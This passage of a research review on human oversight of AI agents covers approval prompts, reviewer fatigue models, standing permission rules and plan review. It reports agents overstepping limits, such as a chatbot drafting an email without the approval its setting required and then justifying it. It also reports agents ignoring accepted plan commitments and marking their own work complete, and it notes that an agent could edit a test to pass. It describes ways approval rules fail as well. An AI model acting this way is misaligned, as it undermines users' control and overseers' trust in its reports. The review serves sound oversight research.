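| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| With full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| Consent ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the conventional prompt, and fell by another 8.3 points with the ledger. The second drop is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate it at 7.9 points, but the data are compatible with anything from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. They hadn't registered their analysis in advance and describe it as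 exploratory.

The ledger was faster than the log, and people understood the situation slightly better with it. But it took twice as long as the conventional prompt and felt much more demanding. It also didn't help with the hardest cases, where a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests with either screen, perhaps because a one-sentence summary compresses the chain too much.

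These figures look worse when unsafe requests are rare. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 requests are unsafe, close to the share that OpenAI's reviewing model denied, and that people behave as they did in the study. With the conventional prompt, they would approve five or six of the unsafe requests and refuse about 82 safe ones. With the ledger, they would approve two or three and refuse about 140. The ledger would stop three more unsafe actions, but it would block 58 more safe ones and take nearly five more hours of the user's time. That could be worthwhile for payments but not for edits to a draft.

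The participants also saw only correct summaries. In real use, software has to work out the consequence by tracking where each file's contents came from. Hossain and colleagues tested this software separately, and it recognised 107 of 120 violations. A confident summary that leaves out the real problem might mislead people more than a bare command would, but the researchers haven't yet tested this.

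### Why the catch rates differ so much

In Hossain and colleagues' study, people refused 45% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 76% with the ledger. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6%. One might have expected them to refuse more, because the commands they saw were clearly dangerous, while many of the violations in the ledger study were invisible in a conventional prompt.

The studies probably differ most in how common unsafe requests were. Half of the requests in the ledger study were unsafe, so participants had good reason to be suspicious of each one. Anthropic's testers saw a single planted command in a session of otherwise ordinary prompts, and some had already approved more than 50 when it appeared.

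When people search images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, they tend to miss more targets if targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that people mainly demand stronger evidence before they report a target, and lose little of their ability to tell one from other objects.

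The comparison is only an analogy, because reading a command differs from searching an image. In some tasks the effect also disappears when people aren't told after each answer whether they were right. Developers get no such feedback when they approve a command, although a long run of approvals with no visible harm may serve as similar feedback.

The participants' role mattered too. Hossain and colleagues asked people to act as reviewers whose only task was to judge requests, while Anthropic's testers had coding to finish and the prompts interrupted it. In research on phishing emails, *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* similarly warns that telling participants what a study is about can make them more suspicious than they would be in daily life. Participants in the ledger study also made only 12 decisions in about 20 minutes, which is hardly enough for approval fatigue to set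 in.

In the browser game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure, in more than 40,000 games. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them. Threats were rarer than in the ledger study, yet players missed fewer of them than people with the conventional prompt did. Rarity therefore can't be the only cause of missed threats, and how much the prompt reveals must matter too. The game isn't presented as an academic study, but it also shows people doing much better when they know their job is to spot threats.

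Anthropic's conditions are closer to everyday use of agents, because danger is rare and the user is busy with something else. The ledger study is better evidence about which screen to show someone who is already paying attention.

Reviewers might do better if danger seemed less rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people search for a letter that was present in only 10% of images (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). People found the letter more often when the researchers added images that always contained it and told them the answer afterwards. Airport security already inserts fake threats into its X-ray images to train and monitor screeners. An approval system could plant fake dangerous commands in the same way, but the benefit in Becker and colleagues' experiments was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. Planting fake commands would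 also give users more prompts to answer.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

If each prompt uses up some of the user's attention, asking about a harmless action makes it more likely that the user will miss a harmful one later. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a formula. A guard gives every action a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones run and sends the rest to a person. The person's reliability at the l-th review is:

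r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

C is the person's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before they start to tire. Reliability is the chance that they stop a dangerous action. It stays at 1 for the first C reviews, then falls by 0.02 with each further review until it reaches 0.2.

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. At the 50th review, reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5, so the reviewer has a 50% chance of missing a dangerous action. From the 65th review on, that chance is 80%.

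Turan applied the formula to 125 actions by coding agents, using risk scores from rules and a language model. A dangerous action can get through either because the guard lets it run without asking or because the guard asks and the tired reviewer approves it. Asking more often reduces the first kind of mistake and increases the second.

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions reviewed at the safest setting | Danger that gets through at that setting | Danger that gets through if the person reviews everything |
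|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, asking about everything was less safe than asking about roughly two thirds of the actions. As a simpler example, suppose an agent takes 100 actions, 10 of them dangerous and spread evenly through the list, and the reviewer has a capacity of 25. The formula predicts that a person who reviews all 100 would miss 4.4 of the 10. If the guard lets 50 actions run without asking, including one dangerous one, the person would review the other 50 and miss 1.2 of the remaining nine dangerous actions, so 2.2 would get through in total.

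If the guard chose those 50 actions at random, however, about five dangerous ones would run without review, and the reviewer would miss another 0.65. The total, about 5.7, is higher than if the person had reviewed everything. With this reviewer, the shorter list is safer only if the guard lets fewer than about 3.6 of the 10 dangerous actions run without review.

Turan didn't measure any of this in people, and says the result follows from assuming that reviewers tire. The percentages also come from an unusual set of 125 actions, chosen to be hard. Turan labelled 83 of them as needing a person's approval or as actions that should never have run. Those labels are debatable, because three versions of a language model, told to act as cautious, pragmatic and strict reviewers, agreed only moderately about which actions were risky. The pragmatic one labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45.

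Anthropic's experiment supports the assumption that people catch less as prompts accumulate, but not the levels of attention in Turan's model. The model's reviewer starts with perfect attention, which never falls below 0.2, while Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of the planted commands early in their sessions, already below that minimum. In the model, cutting the number of prompts restores perfect attention. If real users start out more like Anthropic's testers, they would still miss most of the dangerous commands with fewer prompts, unless the remaining prompts also made them stop and read.

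## Do rules set in advance protect users better than approving each action?

If people approve dangerous actions because they are tired or busy, it might help to have them decide before the agent starts. With standing rules, they choose "allow", "never" or "ask" for each kind of action, and they see a prompt only when the agent tries to take an action marked "ask".

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems and found that 14 let users write policies for the agent. Some of these policies are only instructions in a file that the model reads, so they work only if the model follows them. Claude Code also has permission rules that the software around the model enforces. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks "deny" rules first, then "ask", then "allow", and applies the first rule that matches. A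 user who denies every command for Amazon's cloud service therefore can't also allow a harmless one that lists files.

### Matching an action to a rule

Claude Code's rules for shell commands match the text of the command. A rule that denies commands beginning with `git push`, which sends code to a shared repository, doesn't block `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary. The rule is also useless to people who don't know what `git push` does.

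Ting Yan designed rules for those people in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. The user sets a rule for a consequence, such as spending money, and software works out which tools have that consequence:

1. When the agent connects to a service, a program between the two reads the name, description and expected inputs of each tool.
2. A language model labels the tool by what it can do (such as read, send, delete or spend), how sensitive its data is, and whether it affects other people, money or the physical world.
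3. The program stores the labels and checks them against the user's rules each time the agent calls the tool. If several rules apply, the strictest one wins.

A tool that reads bank transactions, for example, changes nothing, but its labels would include "financial data", so a rule about private information can cover it.

The labelling model makes mistakes. Yan had three people label 120 tools, used 20 of them to refine the model's instructions, and tested it on the other 100. The model chose the right main action for 90% of those tools and exactly the right set of actions for 69%. Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The program missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Sending the model's least confident answers to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

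Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the error rates may be lower in everyday use. They could also be higher if dishonest developers write misleading descriptions, which none of the tested tools had. The model labels each tool as a whole rather than individual calls, so it can't distinguish a harmless use of a versatile tool from a risky one.

Even a correct label doesn't help if the product applies the rule loosely. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested Claude's chatbot, which offers "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. With "Needs approval" selected, the chatbot once created an email draft without asking. When asked why, it said it had inferred permission from the researchers' request. No setting guaranteed that the chatbot would ask users first.

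### The same day under three designs

Yan also compared standing rules directly with approving each action. Yan assigned every action to its category by hand to keep labelling errors out of the comparison. The 113 participants were US residents who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions, which included sorting an inbox, getting to the airport and finishing plans for a trip. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

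Each participant used one of three designs. With direct approval, they allowed or denied all 18 actions. With automated review, a model had judged the actions beforehand. It let eight run and sent ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. It never blocked anything itself, unlike the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. With standing rules, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as checking the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

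| | Direct approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection. After adjusting for differences between actions and the order in which people saw them, Yan estimates that participants with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those with direct approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points less than those with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). After a strict correction for multiple comparisons, only the gap with direct approval remained statistically significant. Participants allowed most necessary actions in all three designs, so those who blocked more overreach were not just refusing everything.

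Rules reduced the number of prompts, but the time they saved is uncertain. Participants with rules spent 13 seconds less on decisions than those with direct approval, and the data are compatible with anything from 46 seconds less to 21 seconds more. About 31 of the 129 seconds they spent on decisions went to writing the rules. On a second, identical day they wouldn't need to write them again, so the saving would grow to about 44 seconds.

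Participants felt in control whichever design they used. None of their ratings, including those for effort and understanding, differed reliably between rules and the other two designs. People who had allowed more overreach did not feel less protected.

### Where the overreach got through

The 35 participants with rules faced seven overreach actions each, 245 in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these, and "allow" rules let 15 run automatically. "Ask" rules prompted participants to decide on the remaining 199, and they approved 133 and denied 66. In all, 148 overreach actions went ahead, and participants had approved about nine in ten of them when prompted.

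Participants with rules also approved each of the seven actions more often than the other two groups did when a prompt appeared:

| Share of prompts approved | Direct approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
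| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since Yan counts an action as overreach even if the participant welcomed it. Nearly everyone was happy for the assistant to call the airport, for example. But that call doesn't explain the difference between the designs, because when it is excluded, participants with rules approved 61% of the overreach they saw, compared with 32% among those using direct approval.

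The comparison in the table is also slightly unfair to the rules, because people who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts about it. They were probably the most cautious, and their refusals are missing from the approval rate. But this can't explain the whole gap. Even if participants had refused all 46 of the overreach actions that their rules settled automatically, they would still have approved 133 of 245, or 54%, well above the 40% for direct approval.

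### Why most rules settled nothing

The 35 participants each wrote four rules, one for each category. Of the 140 rules, 114 (81.4%) were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen participants chose "ask" for all four categories. These participants took the extra step of setting rules, then faced nearly the same decisions as people with direct approval.

The categories left them few good alternatives. A rule of "never spend money" would have blocked the lounge pass and the insurance, but also the $35 ride to the airport that the user had requested. Choosing "never" in all four categories would have blocked all seven overreach actions and six of the 11 necessary ones, while choosing "allow" in all four would have blocked no actions.

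Private information was the exception because neither action in that category was necessary. "Never" would have blocked both without any loss, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". When they set the rule, they couldn't know that neither action would be necessary, and an assistant could plausibly need to look something up in a message on another day. If all 35 had chosen "never" for this category and otherwise behaved the same, they would have blocked 54% of the overreach, about as much as with automated review but less than with direct approval.

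Before the simulated day, Yan asked all participants about two example actions in each category. Among those who later set rules, the two answers differed in 66 of the 140 cases, and 53 of these became "ask" rules. Here "ask" is a reasonable way to say that the decision depends on the details. But in another 22 cases people answered "never" twice or "allow" twice, and only 11 of these became the matching rule, while 10 became "ask". Some people who gave the same firm answer to both examples were unwilling to apply it to the rest of the category.

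Other studies suggest that people commit more readily when a rule is narrower. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked about 200 people whether an assistant could share specific data with specific tools. On average, participants chose "always" for 33.8% of requests and "never" for 10.7%. They therefore settled 44.5% for the future, compared with 18.6% of the rules in Yan's study. They chose "always" more often for entertainment (55.6%) than for finance (22.2%). But a firm answer can still be a poor one. When the assistant requested data it didn't need and participants believed it was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time.

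*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) tested narrower rules more directly with ConLeash, which offers the user a choice of rules when the agent asks for something. If the agent asks to search a sales folder, the user can permanently allow searches in that folder, and a later search of the whole home directory brings up a new prompt. Sixteen people used both ConLeash and a conventional screen where "Always Allow" covered every use of a tool. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the conventional screen.

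This supports the idea that broad categories pushed Yan's participants towards "ask". But 13 of the 16 people said they normally use "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away, so they may have chosen some of the narrow permissions for the same reason. Still, a careless click does less damage when it covers only one folder. Li and colleagues didn't measure whether people blocked more overreach with narrow rules.

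The ConLeash study found that people can write firm prohibitions about specific things. For three further tasks, each participant wrote a limit in ordinary language, such as never sending a particular tax form to anyone. ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 limits. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague for it to interpret.

Some people also prefer to approve each action. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 22.4% of software practitioners said they refuse to give blanket permission and want the agent to ask each time, while 50.5% said they set limits in advance. A system could learn rules from what these people approve, but the researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect only fatigue or a deadline rather than a stable preference.

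### Why people may approve more after setting rules

The high share of "ask" rules explains why so many decisions came back to participants, but not why they then approved more. With direct approval, participants also made every decision, yet they refused most of the overreach. Yan didn't ask participants for their reasons, so any explanation is conjecture.

One possibility is that a prompt feels safer when it results from the user's own rule. Someone who chose "ask me first" sees the assistant stop and ask, as instructed, and may take this as a sign that it is behaving well. They may also feel they have already been careful. Similarly, in an earlier experiment with faulty recommendations, people checked an assistant's advice less closely after answering its questions. Another possibility is that the contrast with routine actions helped people with direct approval. They saw every routine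 action, including the five that the rules let through silently, so a public post or a look at their bank account may have stood out more.

Two of the explanations from studies of approval prompts, that people rush and that they miss what they seldom see, fit poorly here. Participants with rules spent an average of 9.0 seconds on each prompt, compared with 7.9 seconds for direct approval, so they don't seem to have rushed. Overreach made up 52% of their prompts and 39% of those in direct approval, so if rarity were the main problem, the direct-approval group should have done worse.

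Some people also changed their minds. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" to a matching example before the day began, chosen "ask" as the rule, and then been prompted to approve the action. They approved it in 24 of those cases. They may have had good reasons once they saw the details, or the assistant's polite request may have led them to abandon a sound judgment.

The groups may also have differed from the start. Yan first assigned people at random but later recruited more people only for the rules design, and these recruits made up 19 of the rules group's 35 participants. In the original random sample, people with rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than people with direct approval, so the later recruits didn't create the gap. But that sample includes only 16 people with rules, and the confidence interval for the gap runs from 9.8 to 40.2 points.

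The setting limits the result further. The study took about 11 minutes, and nobody's money, messages or files were at risk. Participants set their rules once and used them for one scripted day, so they couldn't revise a rule after an unpleasant surprise, as real users could. The short test also favoured direct approval, because 18 prompts are too few to wear most people out and real use would bring many more. Over a month, the rules might protect users better, or people might keep approving the requests that their "ask" rules trigger.

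### The broad rules developers write

Yan's participants mostly postponed their decisions, whereas many developers approve far too much in advance. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands without a prompt. It adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules that allow nearly as much, such as one that permits anything run through Python. That rule permits far more than its name suggests, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

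Anthropic doesn't clearly say what the 5% and 43% are percentages of. If they refer to all active users, almost everyone who writes such a rule gives the agent nearly unlimited access to the shell. If they refer only to people who have written a rule, about 24% of active users have given the agent that much access. Either way, this is common enough that auto mode ignores these very broad rules, which would otherwise let commands skip its classifier.

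Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have either turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure combines users who turned off all prompts, and so have no protection from them, with users who made a narrow and probably sensible rule, for example to stop Claude Code from asking about one test command. The 25% of interactive sessions that start with prompts turned off are a clearer sign of risk.

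Rules can also help the models that review actions in place of users. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the reviewers in three widely used coding agents. Given only the user's original request, the reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that the user hadn't authorised. In one example, a reviewer approved an agent's proposal to delete someone else's files, but blocked it once the request restricted whose files the agent could delete. Users don't have to answer more prompts, but they do have to think of the restriction, and whatever made them leave it out of the request makes that difficult.

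### Permission to act and what the user wants

An agent can obey every permission rule and still not do what the user wanted. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed other projects as well. A rule about file access would not have stopped it, because it had permission to edit every file it touched.

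Structured choices about requirements can establish what the task includes. Before the trip, an assistant could have asked whether the traveller wanted insurance, a lounge pass, both or neither. The answer would have made clear whether each purchase was part of the task, which the rule "ask before spending money" can't do.

Yan tested only rules about permission. Participants received a finished list of tasks and could not say what they wanted from the trip, so the weak results for standing rules are not evidence against asking people about their goals. The results do suggest a risk in asking questions early. If "decide later" is one of the answers, many people will choose it, and the system will have to ask them again when they may be more inclined to say yes.

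## Does reviewing a whole plan work, and does the agent keep to it?

Plan review falls between answering questions in advance and approving each action. The agent explores the task without changing anything, then submits a plan for the user to edit, reject or accept. The user makes one larger decision instead of dozens of small ones, at a point when there is a concrete plan to look at and changing it takes only some rewriting.

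The weakness of approving a whole plan at once is that users also accept the parts they skipped. Reviewing a plan protects them only if they notice what is wrong with it and the agent then follows the plan.

### What a rejected plan can mean

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Part of the gap arises because one objection is enough to reject a whole plan. If users objected to each decision in a plan 3% of the time, they would reject 39% of plans with 16 independent decisions (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39).

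Anthropic doesn't report why users rejected the plans, but *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) recorded what developers asked for when they sent plans back. It observed 16 developers using the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agents submitted 39 plans, and the developers asked for revisions 21 times. Of their 54 requests, 12 were about how the plan was presented and only seven asked for the software to behave differently. The tasks were harmless features for a bookmark manager, so there was little danger to catch, and developers sent plans back as a normal part of refining them. Many of the rejections in Anthropic's figure may also reflect users' preferences rather than dangers they spotted.

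People also choose when to ask for a plan. In interviews for the same project, developers said they often had the agent make small changes without a plan and saved planning for large features, unfamiliar systems and sensitive components. So they mostly see plans for work where they expect to disagree with something, whereas permission prompts also interrupt routine work.

As with permission prompts, the rejection rate doesn't measure whether people reject the right plans. To measure that, researchers need to give reviewers plans with known faults.

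### Trusting a plan that looks right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports such a test with 248 people recruited online. Each person used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent's initial plan was correct for three of the tasks and flawed for the other three.

The experiment had a two-by-two design. Participants either could edit the plan or had to take it as it was. Separately, they either checked and corrected each action or let the agent run by itself. This made four groups of about 60 people. Everyone was asked whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. These are the results for the 63 people who could change neither the plan nor the actions:

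| Task | Initial plan | Trusted the plan | Agent got the correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy euros and sell dollars | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change an alarm | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights there and back | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of participants trusted a flawed plan and 87% trusted a correct one, so their trust barely depended on the plan's quality. The currency plan shows why. It was tidy and mentioned both transactions, but it put them in a single step. This agent could take only one action per step, as a tutorial had explained to participants beforehand, so it always skipped one of the transactions.

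Being able to edit the plan didn't make people's trust more accurate. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Some fixed the currency plan, which raised the share of correct results from zero to between 10% and 13%. But people also damaged the three correct plans, whose average quality scores fell from 5, the top score, to between 4.3 and 4.8. On the alarm task, the agent got the right result for 75% and 82% of people in the two groups that could edit, compared with 95% and 89% in the two that couldn't.

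Across all six tasks, the four groups got correct results 47% to 56% of the time, and the differences between groups were not significant. People who took part in planning found the work more mentally demanding and felt less confident about the plan. One participant found planning hard and wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

The table also shows that reading a plan can tell users little about the result. The flawed credit card plan usually worked. The plan for Japan was correct, but when the agent carried it out, it tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, which nobody could have caught by reading the plan. Participants who could correct individual actions raised the success rate on that task to 22% or 23%.

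The study by He and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, a model several generations old, and a rigid plan format that caused some of the faults. Participants worked on assigned tasks with no real money at stake, and they couldn't revise the plan once the agent had started. Current models should write fewer flawed plans, but people won't necessarily be better at spotting the ones that remain, which may look just as orderly.

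### Marking the parts that might be wrong

Developers read plans selectively too. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners from their professional networks, and six said they reviewed plans superficially. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but later inspected the code line by line. Another read at most a page and said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved them 30 minutes during deployment. A third said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

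Reading more carefully wouldn't have solved every problem, because a plan can depend on something it doesn't mention. One interviewee described a plan that used a component the company's network rules made unusable. The agent had overlooked the relevant rule, which was buried in another team's wiki.

Felder and colleagues built Waypoint to direct a reader's limited attention to such points. It instructs the coding agent to write its plan in a fixed structure:

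- The plan lists the code and documents the agent inspected and the sources it couldn't reach.
- Each important assumption comes with its basis, which can be evidence in the code, an outside source, a check the agent will run later, or nothing. If there is no evidence in the code, the plan must name a later check or state what happens if the assumption is false.
- Each unusual decision appears with its reasons and the alternatives the agent rejected.
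- Each phase of the work ends with criteria for deciding whether it is complete.
- Details that only the agent needs are folded away until the reader opens them.

The developer can attach a comment to any passage, reject an assumption or decision, edit the text, or change the criteria. The agent then revises the plan, and nothing runs until the developer accepts it.

Waypoint treats every assumption and decision as accepted unless the developer challenges it. Felder and colleagues chose this because requiring a click on each one could bring back the routine approval they wanted to avoid. The drawback is that assumptions the developer never read get the same status as those they considered. For the study, Waypoint logged how long each section stayed on screen, so a later version could flag important assumptions the developer had scrolled past.

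### What the longer review achieved

The 16 developers each planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the native plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. The features were a Trash folder for deleted bookmarks and a way to arrange bookmarks by hand. Half the developers used Claude Code and half used Codex, and the researchers varied the order. The developers decided when a plan was ready.

Review and revision took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes with native plan mode, including the time the agent spent revising. Developers asked for the same number of revisions, 21, with both. But they made more separate requests with Waypoint, and the requests were about different things:

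| What developers asked for | Native plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, completion criteria or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Different software behaviour | 7 | 15 |
| A particular way of building something | 7 | 6 |
| Clarification or more detail | 14 | 25 |
| Changes to the plan's presentation | 12 | 7 |
| Changes to how the agent ran the session | 8 | 2 |
| Nothing, only approval of a part | 0 | 8 |
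| Total | 54 | 83 |

The first three rows contain the requests most likely to affect the product. Developers made 41 of these with Waypoint and 20 with native plan mode, but they also spent slightly more than twice as long with Waypoint. Waypoint may have helped them find more to correct, or they may have found more only because they spent longer looking, and the study can't separate these explanations.

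Developers felt more in control with Waypoint (4.13 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25) and didn't report a heavier workload. They were also more willing to let the agent carry out the plan by itself (3.88, compared with 3.38), and 15 of the 16 said Waypoint helped them better understand what the agent would do, but they did no better on a short quiz. The quiz is a weak measure, since only one of its three questions was about the plan and the other two were about an unfamiliar codebase.

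Felder and colleagues had agents implement all 32 accepted plans without human help. Every implementation passed all the tests of the requested features, but so did 16 others that agents built without a plan. Neither kind of review therefore improved the software on these tests.

However, the tests covered only the database and the server, not what users see on the screen. One implementation from a native plan passed every test even though the agent never built the planned web and mobile screens. The tests also couldn't show whether an agent had followed the developers' own additions, which matter most here because they record what the developers wanted beyond the original request.

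Ten more minutes of review is hard to justify for a small bug fix. Fourteen of the 16 developers said Waypoint made them more confident about large or risky changes, where a mistake could easily take longer than ten minutes to repair. But the study used two moderately sized features, so it didn't test whether the extra review time is worthwhile for large or risky changes.

### Does an accepted plan bind the agent?

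Felder and colleagues checked whether agents had kept 51 commitments that developers had added to their plans. The agents kept 42 and ignored or only partly fulfilled the other nine. They kept 31 of 33 with Waypoint and 11 of 18 with native plans.

Most of the broken commitments in the native plans were about checking the work. One developer asked the agent to compare the finished feature with every requirement in the original request. The accepted plan included this comparison, but the agent finished without doing it. With Waypoint, one agent built the server side of a restore function but left out the requested interface. Another arranged a list using a mechanism the plan explicitly ruled out.

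The difference between 31 of 33 and 11 of 18 doesn't show that a better plan format makes agents more likely to keep their commitments, because Waypoint also told the agents to check each criterion and record the evidence during implementation, and the two groups of commitments differed in kind. Implementation took longer and cost more with Waypoint (21.7 minutes and $4.15, compared with 15.0 minutes and $3.29).

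*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed many more runs, with 16,991 attempts by coding agents to fix real software problems. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. The plan was part of the agent's instructions, but no software enforced it. The researchers also tried having no plan, and plans with phases removed, added, reordered or repeated as reminders.

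They scored how closely each run followed its plan:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of the planned phases that the agent carried out, and order is the share it carried out in the right sequence. Fidelity starts at 1 and falls if the agent adds phases of its own. Suppose an agent finds the code, patches it and stops. It has completed two of the four planned phases, in the right order, and added none. Its score is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.63, which looks respectable even though the agent skipped half the plan.

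With the standard plan, the averages for the four models ranged from about 0.72 to 0.92. The plan accounted for only some of this, since two of the models, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, followed much of the same routine without any plan, presumably because they had learned it in training. When the plan put patching the code before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first. When the researchers removed the reproduction phase, both models often carried it out anyway.

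This suggests that users should worry most about decisions that differ from what the model usually does. An agent may appear to follow a conventional plan because it would have done the same without one. An unusual choice, which the user may have made for a good reason, is a better test of whether the plan affects what the agent does.

Repeating the plan every five steps raised success rates for all four models. Liu and colleagues suggest that instructions lose influence as a long task fills the model's context with files and error messages. Compliance was 13% lower on average on a harder set of problems, although that comparison used only 31 problems. Plans with a missing phase generally did worse than no plan, but many of DeepSeek-R1's failures with these plans came from badly formatted tool calls.

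The plans in this study were standard routines written by developers, not plans a user had read and accepted, and they described how to work rather than what to build. Departing from such a routine can be sensible. Without a plan, agents fixed some bugs they had otherwise failed to fix, because they no longer got stuck on a faulty test meant to reproduce the bug. A user who wants the bug fixed has no reason to object. But when the user has decided something about the product, such as how long it keeps deleted items, an agent that departs from that part of the plan isn't doing what they asked.

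### From a choice to a test that can fail

Another model can check for broken commitments by reading the record of a run. *What Is Your Agent's GPA? (2025)* describes a judge that finds the agent's plan in the record and scores whether its actions followed the plan or a justified revision. Liu and colleagues warn that such scores can be expensive and unstable. Turning a commitment into an acceptance test is safer where possible. The test runs the finished product and passes only if the product does what the user asked for.

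One of Felder and colleagues' participants wanted deleted bookmarks to stay in the Trash for 30 days. The original request had made automatic deletion optional, so an agent could ignore this wish and still pass all the researchers' tests. Suppose the participant had settled the matter through a structured choice: should a deleted bookmark stay recoverable for 7 days, for 30 days, or until the user removes it? The answer "30 days" could become a test like this:

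1. Write the choice as a commitment: "A deleted bookmark stays recoverable for 30 days, and then the software removes it."
2. Create two bookmarks tagged "travel", set the software's clock to 1 March and delete them both.
3. Move the clock to 30 March, 29 days later, and run the automatic clean-up. Both bookmarks must still be in the Trash. Restore one, and check that it still has its tag.
4. Move the clock to 1 April, 31 days after the deletion, and run the clean-up again. The bookmark still in the Trash must be gone, and the restored one must remain.

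An agent that chose 7 days or deleted bookmarks immediately would fail at step 3. An agent that chose 60 days or never built the clean-up would fail at step 4. A test that only checked that a deleted bookmark appears in the Trash would miss all of these mistakes except immediate deletion.

The test should also fail before the agent starts work, when the software has no Trash. If it passes at that point, it isn't testing the choice. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the test. Otherwise, it could change the 30 days to 7 in both the code and the test and still pass.

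Someone still has to decide what the user's choice means. This test counts 30 days from deletion, but the user might have meant 30 days since they last opened the bookmark. Most users can't read test code, but they can check an example: "If you delete a bookmark on 1 March, you can restore it on 30 March but not on 1 April."

Other wishes need a person to judge the result. The participant also wanted the Trash to show how many days remained. A test can check that the page shows the right number, but not whether people will notice it. Waypoint labels each criterion as one the agent can check or one that needs human judgement, and it doesn't let the agent mark the second kind as complete.

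The 16 Waypoint plans contained 210 criteria. Agents marked all 161 checkable criteria as complete and attached evidence. The other 49 remained open because nobody reviewed them in the experiment. Agents still broke two of the developers' commitments in these implementations, so marking every checkable criterion as complete didn't mean they had kept every commitment. Agents also marked their own work, which is a reason to have something else run the tests.

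### Turning intent into logic

Acceptance tests suit software that someone can run repeatedly with different dates. They are less suited to an agent that books a trip, because it runs only once and the user's conditions depend on one another. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind the requirement tree) translates such conditions into formal logic.

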